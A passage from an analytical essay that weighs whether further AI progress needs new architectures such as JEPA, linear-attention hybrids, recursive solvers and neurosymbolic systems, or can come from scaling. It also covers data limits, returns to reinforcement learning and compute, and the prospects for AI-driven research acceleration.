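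‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λR

where z_t is the embedding at time t, a_t is the action taken and F is the predictor. Without the term R, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect and useless. R penalises this, and λ sets how heavily.

Although the "A" in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA is mostly a choice of what to predict, and its predictors are usually transformers. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of the model could plan simple pick-and-place tasks in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It learned a lot from little robot data, but this result doesn't show whether JEPA does better than other approaches at equal compute.

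Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, came closer to the test. They trained one model to predict the embedding of a text about an image or video, and another to predict the text's tokens. Both had the same vision encoder, data, batch size and number of training steps. The embedding model did better at captioning and classification with about half as many trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues think this is because many questions have several good answers. If someone flips a light switch down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right. A token predictor has to learn the two wordings separately, while an encoder can give them similar embeddings.

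This is a real improvement at equal data, but the models were small and the tasks involved recognising what is in a picture. The predictor also started from eight layers of Llama 3.2, which had been trained to predict tokens, so the result doesn't show that embedding prediction could replace token prediction from the start of training.

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, tried the idea on language models. They kept the transformer and next-token prediction, and added a loss term that trains the model to predict the embedding of a piece of code from the embedding of its English description. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to turn descriptions into text-search patterns. The model was right 71% of the time with the extra term and 52% without it, although the next-token loss was about the same.

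The extra term needs paired data and an additional pass through the network. Huang and colleagues report that it still helps at comparable compute if they apply it to only some training batches. For fine-tuning on narrow tasks, that satisfies the first part of the test. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) cautions that aligning paired embeddings doesn't guarantee accurate or stable predictions. *DLLM-JEPA* adapts the method to a different kind of language model without needing paired data, and gains 1.8 points on a school mathematics test.

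### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to Financial Express's *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months. Research papers are therefore the fair way to judge it for now.

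The most important result comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and its predictions become subgoals for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level version used less computing power to plan. The higher levels had learned to keep the robot's position and discard the pose of its legs.

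French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) suggests that, if the jump holds up, long-term planning is a problem of architecture, not data. Another result in the paper counts against this. Three levels did poorly on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, and Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is that the training episodes were too short, which left the model with only 58% of the data. The comparison was also between one JEPA and several, so it shows that hierarchy helps a JEPA but doesn't test whether a JEPA beats a model that predicts pixels or tokens.

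Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, address scale. French Tech Journal groups this work with AMI's, but the paper comes from Meta and universities in Montreal. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 collections of robot data, and the error followed

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is again the floor, and the γ term lets the benefit of each tenfold increase in compute change as compute grows. Planning success also rose with compute. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could solve the object-handling tasks. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

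This supports JEPA, and it also supports scaling, because the predictor is a transformer that improves with compute much as language models do. Method also mattered, since the predictor scaled predictably with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not with V-JEPA 2. But a curve for one family of models can't show whether a rival would improve faster, so the second part of the test is still unanswered.

JEPA also faces the problem of compounding errors, which LeCun criticizes in language models. RoboJEPA feeds its predictions back in as inputs, so Zholus and colleagues trained it on its own outputs to keep mistakes from building up. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) notes that in a hierarchy, a bad subgoal at the top can spread errors to the levels below. The paper's proposed remedy includes a transformer that generates actions autoregressively.

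### Recurrence and learned memory

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and linear attention instead keep a summary of fixed size and update it at every token. In the simplest version, the summary S is a table of numbers, and

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

where k_t acts as a label for the new information and v_t as its content. Reading a long text then costs the same per token from beginning to end. But a fixed summary can't hold everything, and a model that has read a phone book this way may be unable to repeat a particular number.

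*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Nvidia, is close to an ideal version of the first part of the test. It compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

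Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) also looked at scaling. Its model uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and it matched a full-attention model with about 14% less training compute. The larger gain is in speed, since it generates text up to six times as fast when the context is a million tokens long. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used a similar hybrid but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025, saying that the hybrid had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The second part of the test is meant to catch this kind of reversal. Together, the two cases suggest that whether a hybrid scales depends on the details of its design.

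Google researchers have gone further and let part of the network learn while it reads. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024), the memory is itself a small network M. For each token, the system measures how badly M recalls the content v from the label k,

‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

and adjusts M's parameters to reduce the error. Surprising tokens change the memory most, and old material gradually fades. *Nested Learning* (2025), from an overlapping team, generalises this to a network whose parts learn at different speeds, some at every token and others rarely.

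These are the alternatives most relevant to continual learning. Both papers report better results than transformers of equal size, but the larger of Nested Learning's main language models had only 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. That comes to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute, roughly 1/27,000 of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Remembering a long document is also much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

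### Small recursive solvers

In the summer of 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of only 27 million parameters, attracted attention by scoring 40% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its developers attributed the score to two linked modules modelled on the brain, a slow one for planning and a fast one for detail.

ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and then examined which parts of the system produced that score. The result was real, but the brain-like design explained little of it. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five points. An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for revision mattered much more, and going from no revision to one added about 13 points. Training on altered copies of the puzzles also helped.

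Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model drops the hierarchy and uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and its intermediate working, updates the working several times, revises the answer, and repeats. This gives a shallow network many sequential steps without generating text. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won ARC Prize's $50,000 first prize for papers in 2025.

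These scores are remarkable for the solvers' size, but the solvers had trained on ARC puzzles and can do nothing else, so comparing them with a general model means little. Making them larger is also a problem. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made the results worse because the larger network overfitted its small set of training puzzles. The loop is the part that developers could reuse, by putting it around a large transformer.

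### Rules and programs

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger began by testing how well the symbolic part works alone. Their system, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It evolves small programs and keeps those that describe a puzzle's examples most compactly. "Delete every shape except the largest" is shorter than a list of every coloured cell, and it also works on the next grid.

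AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition scored 12.64%, but on private puzzles, which developers can't study. The ensemble result is more convincing because it comes from the competition's leaderboard. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with 24.03%, AlexNot reached 31.53%. If the two systems' successes were independent, the expected score would be

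1 − (1 − 0.2403)(1 − 0.1333) ≈ 34%

so they evidently solve rather different puzzles, which is what advocates of hybrids would predict.

At equal cost, AlexNot would probably beat any large model. It is doubtful that it would keep that lead with more compute, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. With 50 building blocks, there are about 300 million five-step programs and 10^17 ten-step programs. A clever search skips most of them, but it needs good guesses about where to look, which neural networks are good at making. Other entrants passed 90% on the private puzzles in 2026.

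Marcus describes a similar division of labour in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers at Tufts University paired a neural network with a symbolic planner for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which robot-control models broke down as the number of rings increased. A planner works very well for a puzzle with three pegs and exact rules, but to use one in a kitchen, someone still has to supply the rules or build a system that learns them.

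### Are present systems already neurosymbolic?

Marcus argues that the hybrids have already won. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* claims that the leading companies are quietly moving towards the approach he has long recommended. He gave Claude Code as an example in a 2026 talk, which Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises. By November, according to a column in Infobae, he was saying that everyone now uses this approach and nobody wants to admit it.

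This argument has some merit. Claude Code's harness has more than 500,000 lines of code, and a study cited by Infobae estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop. Hard rules can also do things that training can't. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to produce an exact output format 93% of the time, and reached 100% only after adding a program that blocked anything else. The best example for Marcus's view may be the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which people trust because Lean, a symbolic program, checked every line.

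A system is neurosymbolic only if its symbolic part does some of the reasoning. If surrounding a network with ordinary code were enough, the first ChatGPT would qualify because it ran on a website. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, define the field broadly as integrating the capabilities of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, more specifically means systems that reuse symbolic knowledge and become smaller as a result. He presents this as an alternative to ever more compute and chain-of-thought prompting, so he would hardly count a large reasoning model with a harness as a success for the approach.

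Much of what a harness does is also closer to administration than to reasoning, such as handling permissions, tools and memory. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. If symbolic code were supplying the intelligence, we would expect better systems to need more of it. Faisal reports that the team behind one prize-winning agent in the ARC-AGI-3 competition credited better base models for its gains and found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance.

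Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can be used to separate the contribution of the models from that of the harnesses they run in. According to Infobae, Google's own memory features raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 63.9% to 99.1%. But the best score with the minimal harness rose from almost nothing to 81.2% in eight months, and nearly all of that rise must have come from the models.

### Who wrote Astra's symbols?

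Marcus also argues, correctly, that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of its environment. In one game, ARC Prize found notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two mechanisms. With a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat, for predicting patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened.

The reply is that Astra learned to do this. In the minimal harness, nothing outside the model executes the notes. The network writes them and reads them back as ordinary text, and no programmer defined "extend8" for it. Earlier models could write notes too, so the opportunity to use symbols was not what OpenAI changed. But those models often got the rules wrong. ARC Prize observed that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would correctly identify an action's local effect and still misunderstand the game.

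Marcus could answer that he never cared who writes the symbols. People have to learn algebra too, and it makes them better reasoners. That is a reasonable claim about what good reasoning involves, and Astra supports it, but Astra doesn't support the stronger claim that engineers must build a separate symbolic component because networks can't learn to handle symbols. The version of Astra that runs code is a mixed case, because the model writes the program and a human-designed Python interpreter executes it exactly. Even there, it is hard to tell which part accounts for the results. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, admits that his earlier agent combined several such ideas and left their separate contributions unclear.

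Marcus also describes the current additions as patches and says the field needs to start again from scratch. He can hold both views if crude hybrids are good and principled ones would be better. But he can't credit neurosymbolic AI for every success of today's systems and blame neural networks for every failure.

### What counts as a new architecture?

Frontier models have changed a good deal since 2017. Many now use mixtures of experts, forms of attention that need less compute, and external tools, and ARC Prize describes leading systems as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. Even world models, which LeCun contrasts with language models, can be transformers. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, is an "autoregressive diffusion transformer", and the company says its performance improves with more compute. So whether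 progress has needed a new architecture depends on how much a design must change to count as new.

| What counts as new | Example | Has progress needed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A network without attention | Pure state-space models | No sign of it. The strongest models with published designs still use attention. |
| Any change to the transformer's layers | Mixtures of experts, linear-attention hybrids | Yes, to a degree, but ordinary research has supplied these changes for years. |
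| A different prediction target | JEPA | Not in language or mathematics. It is promising in vision and robotics. |
| A network together with its software | Claude Code, Astra with a code sandbox | Often, for long tasks, though the network inside can stay the same. |

The architecture claim is true under the second and fourth readings, but it hardly challenges current practice because developers already work that way. The first and third readings would seriously challenge current practice, but there is little evidence for them so far.

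Altman's bet is a more useful standard because it specifies a size of improvement, equal to the transformer's gain over the LSTM. That gain was about eightfold even for tiny networks, while Kimi Linear's is 1.16-fold. Titans, Nested Learning and JEPA might do better, but finding out would require training them at a thousand times their published scale and comparing them with a transformer trained on the same budget.

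## Can scaling continue, and how soon could new ideas arrive?

Testing a new architecture at full scale would take chips that the leading companies now use for transformers. These companies have little reason to divert those chips while more data and compute keep improving the models they already sell. If data or compute runs short, progress will depend more on how quickly researchers find new ideas.

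### How much text is left?

Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and training tokens grow together, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. Developers who train small models on far more data than the rule recommends would reach that point sooner.

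In April 2025 Alibaba released its open-weight Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 12% of the central estimate. If the largest training sets doubled every year from then, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in late 2026 and 300 trillion in 2028. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close they already are to 300 trillion.

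Running out of text would not stop progress immediately. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the limited size of the training set added about 0.075 to Chinchilla's loss. At 300 trillion tokens it would add only about 0.010, and even unlimited text of the same kind could not lower the loss by more than that. The law may not hold so far beyond the experiments it was based on, and average loss over all text is a poor measure of rare skills. A shortage of particular kinds of data, such as records of how experts do their jobs, may be more pressing.

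### Training on text that models wrote

Developers can also have models write new training data, known as synthetic data, but this can go wrong. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text that its previous version had written, and its predictions got worse with each generation.

Rare material tends to disappear first. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000). A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't pass it on.

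Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. They worked out the effect exactly for a simple statistical model. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error after n generations was n times the initial error. When the data accumulated, the error grew only by a factor of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

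which never exceeds 1.65. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes matter less and less. Small language models showed the same contrast.

Checking synthetic data also helps. A model can write many solutions to a mathematics problem and keep only those that a program confirms, so the program supplies information the model lacked. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says synthetic data has worked fairly well for mathematics and code, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Most other work has no such checker. The article says AI will probably need new paradigms to learn more from each example. Even if that is right, the new paradigm could be a training method rather than an architecture.

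### The returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how far reinforcement learning can go in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's success rate R on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, and M is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling. B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, M is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours and 56.4% after 10,000. Another 90,000 GPU-hours add only about three points, bringing it to 59.6%.

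The flattening alone is unsurprising, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The differences between reinforcement learning recipes are more informative. Different recipes levelled off at different success rates, although many common adjustments changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. A developer whose reinforcement learning has stopped helping can therefore improve the recipe or start again from a better base model.

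Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor even before the ceiling. He compared two charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on AIME, a school mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. By that reading, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes about ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning compute. However, OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, and the charts cover only one model on one exam.

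*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training budget, because scaling it further then requires a much larger increase in the total. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total budget by 9% if it starts at 1% of the budget, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by September 2026, but better base models may have made up for weaker returns from reinforcement learning.

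### Paying for every answer

Ord's separate objection to inference compute is that its cost recurs with every answer. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over billions of answers. If it instead has the model reason for ten times as long, it pays ten times as much for each answer. Ord argued that much of the improvement in reasoning models came from this longer reasoning, so a model's usefulness at a given price may not have risen as much as its score.

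Falling prices weaken this objection. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest rate, a year's fall would nearly cancel the cost of a tenfold increase in reasoning. Developers can also shift some of the inference cost to training by training the next model on the best long answers, as DeepSeek did when it made R1. The extra cost is therefore temporary for any particular task, but it remains for the hardest tasks because users who want the best result keep moving to the newest and most expensive settings.

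### Money and power

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Three more years of growth at that rate would take the total to about $4 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the current US economy. Electricity is also a constraint. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres put the largest in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A site ten times as large would need nearly as much power as New York City uses on a hot summer day, although more efficient chips would reduce the demand. Companies can keep expanding for some years, but only if AI earns enough to persuade investors to fund the expansion.

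### How much compute does a new idea need?

If compute growth slows, researchers may still find better methods, provided that finding them takes little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4 is about 500,000 times as high.

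Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. Capping each project at the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, took about as much computing capacity as 50 H100s.

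The compute used in experiments for each innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding cases where it was negligible. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, still a tenth to a hundredth of what it took to train the leading models of 2025.

These figures leave out much of the compute used in research. Barnett counted the experiments reported in successful papers but not failures, earlier work or most of the later large-scale tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

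The transformer shows why testing an architecture can take more compute than inventing it. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a small experiment could show that it was better but not how much better it would be at larger scale. Barnett's evidence suggests that researchers could still think of the next architecture during a compute shortage. But they might take longer to find out which of many candidates is worth a large training run.

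### Do breakthroughs use up the supply of ideas?

The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, but they may be exploring fewer directions. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It uses each paper's most distinctive keywords to calculate a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed level for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. Of researchers' 918,862 moves between AI, systems and theory, 54% were into AI.

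Lu and colleagues tracked individual ideas by counting nouns. They treated a noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and as dead after three years below that level. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and again after the transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of ideas in use also grew towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough, then fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a stronger breakthrough draws in more researchers and leaves less variety for building the next one.

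Nouns are a rough measure of ideas. "Mixture of experts" combines old words, and the Chinchilla correction changed how companies spent billions of dollars without introducing a new term. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, but phrases don't measure an idea's importance either. Their corpus also leaves out whatever companies keep secret.

The results are less pessimistic than the title. Keyword attention did not narrow after AlexNet, so the sharp narrowing has happened only once. AI also kept producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science, and fewer of its ideas died out. Lu and colleagues see signs of another decline after the large language models of 2022 but say they have too few years of data to make a definite claim.

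The narrowing hasn't visibly delayed a breakthrough either. Lu and colleagues date the three breakthroughs to 2012, 2017 and 2022, five years apart each time. Three dates are too few to predict a fourth, but they don't show ideas arriving more slowly. Lu and colleagues also think the seeds of the next breakthrough almost certainly exist already. For decades before 2012, only a minority of researchers were interested in neural networks, so the lack of a successful rival to the transformer today is weak evidence that none is coming.

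### Could AI find the missing ideas?

Jakub Pachocki forecasts an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, based on AI's sudden success in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before they succeeded, and Pachocki notes that people in deep learning have often missed simple insights for years. Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in December 2025 that models generalise too poorly for AGI to be imminent, now also compares AI research to mathematics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes him as saying that both fields have many easy discoveries that a sufficiently persistent searcher could make.

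Mathematical proofs are much easier to check than new architectures. Lean can verify a proof however it was found, but no program can confirm from a small experiment that a new network will still be better at ten thousand times the scale. Pachocki accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with architectures. If they are right, AI may be slowest to help with the kind of discovery that would be necessary under the architecture claim.

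If AI improves some parts of AI development much more than others, progress can speed up briefly and then slow. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes the second a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half. Making the second process a million times cheaper would save hardly anything more, because the cost of the first would stay the same. Rapid progress would resume only if AI learned to improve the first process too.

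So far AI has mostly helped human researchers work faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic comes from the use of AI, a figure METR considers very uncertain. In a post reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

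Critics have also questioned how much AI contributed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), says some point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute to run experiments and AI assistants. Using more for either could speed up research without making the final training runs larger.

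### How strong is the feedback loop?

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Whether this speeds up progress indefinitely depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as

d + r × c > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The term d measures how better algorithms directly affect the rate of new improvements, r measures how strongly that rate responds to AI capability, and c measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve. If the sum is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress continues, but its percentage rate falls unless the company adds researchers or chips. In established industries, d alone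 is well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research becomes a self-sustaining loop if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes it at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched. At 16 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by about four annually, while a self-sustaining loop would need a factor of about nine. The gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out such a loop soon.

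Ramez Naam, who links to the same model, is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. He gives more weight to what OpenAI's research produced than to how much AI it used. In a follow-up post, he notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. But experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the count doesn't show whether AI helped researchers choose better experiments.

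Time is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a theoretical paper published by Forethought, shows that capability can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without that. If each cycle includes a pretraining run of several months, faster thinking shortens only the rest of the cycle.

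### What would a million AI researchers discover?

The optimists and Naam differ most over how much additional researchers would produce. Naam examines the assumptions about this in two models of self-improvement. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast from the same starting level. Ten doublings would make research about 1,000 times as fast under the first assumption and about 14,000 times as fast under the second.

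Naam thinks the evidence from large groups of agents suggests logarithmic returns or worse. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount, so ten doublings bring only ten times the gain of the first. That would be too little to sustain the loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Naam admits the experiments are few and imperfect.

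His evidence is strongest for many agents working on one hard problem, where they can duplicate one another's attempts. He accepts that when jobs are independent, the amount of work done can grow in proportion to the number of agents. The benefit of adding agents to AI research therefore depends largely on whether that research consists mainly of thousands of separate small questions or a few deep ones.

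How soon new ideas arrive also depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share today's chips, most of their ideas might wait a long time to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only attempt they found to measure this trade-off, which used data from AI companies, was inconclusive. Barnett's catalogue gives the optimists some support, since many past innovations needed only small experiments. But the share of OpenAI's compute used for research other than final training runs supports Naam. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR isn't confident of that conclusion.

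Pachocki's forecast could come true even if Naam is right about the feedback loop. Naam argues against a runaway acceleration, but an architecture as good as the one Altman is betting on would require only one major discovery. Naam does doubt that parallel agents help nearly as much with conceptual breakthroughs as with searching among known options. The success in mathematics makes that doubt less persuasive than it was a year ago, though people chose the problems and provided some of the direction.

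Forecasts of when AI could do such research alone are therefore uncertain. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An AI system might propose a better architecture before then, but its developer would still need a large training run, probably lasting months, to find out whether it was still better at full scale.
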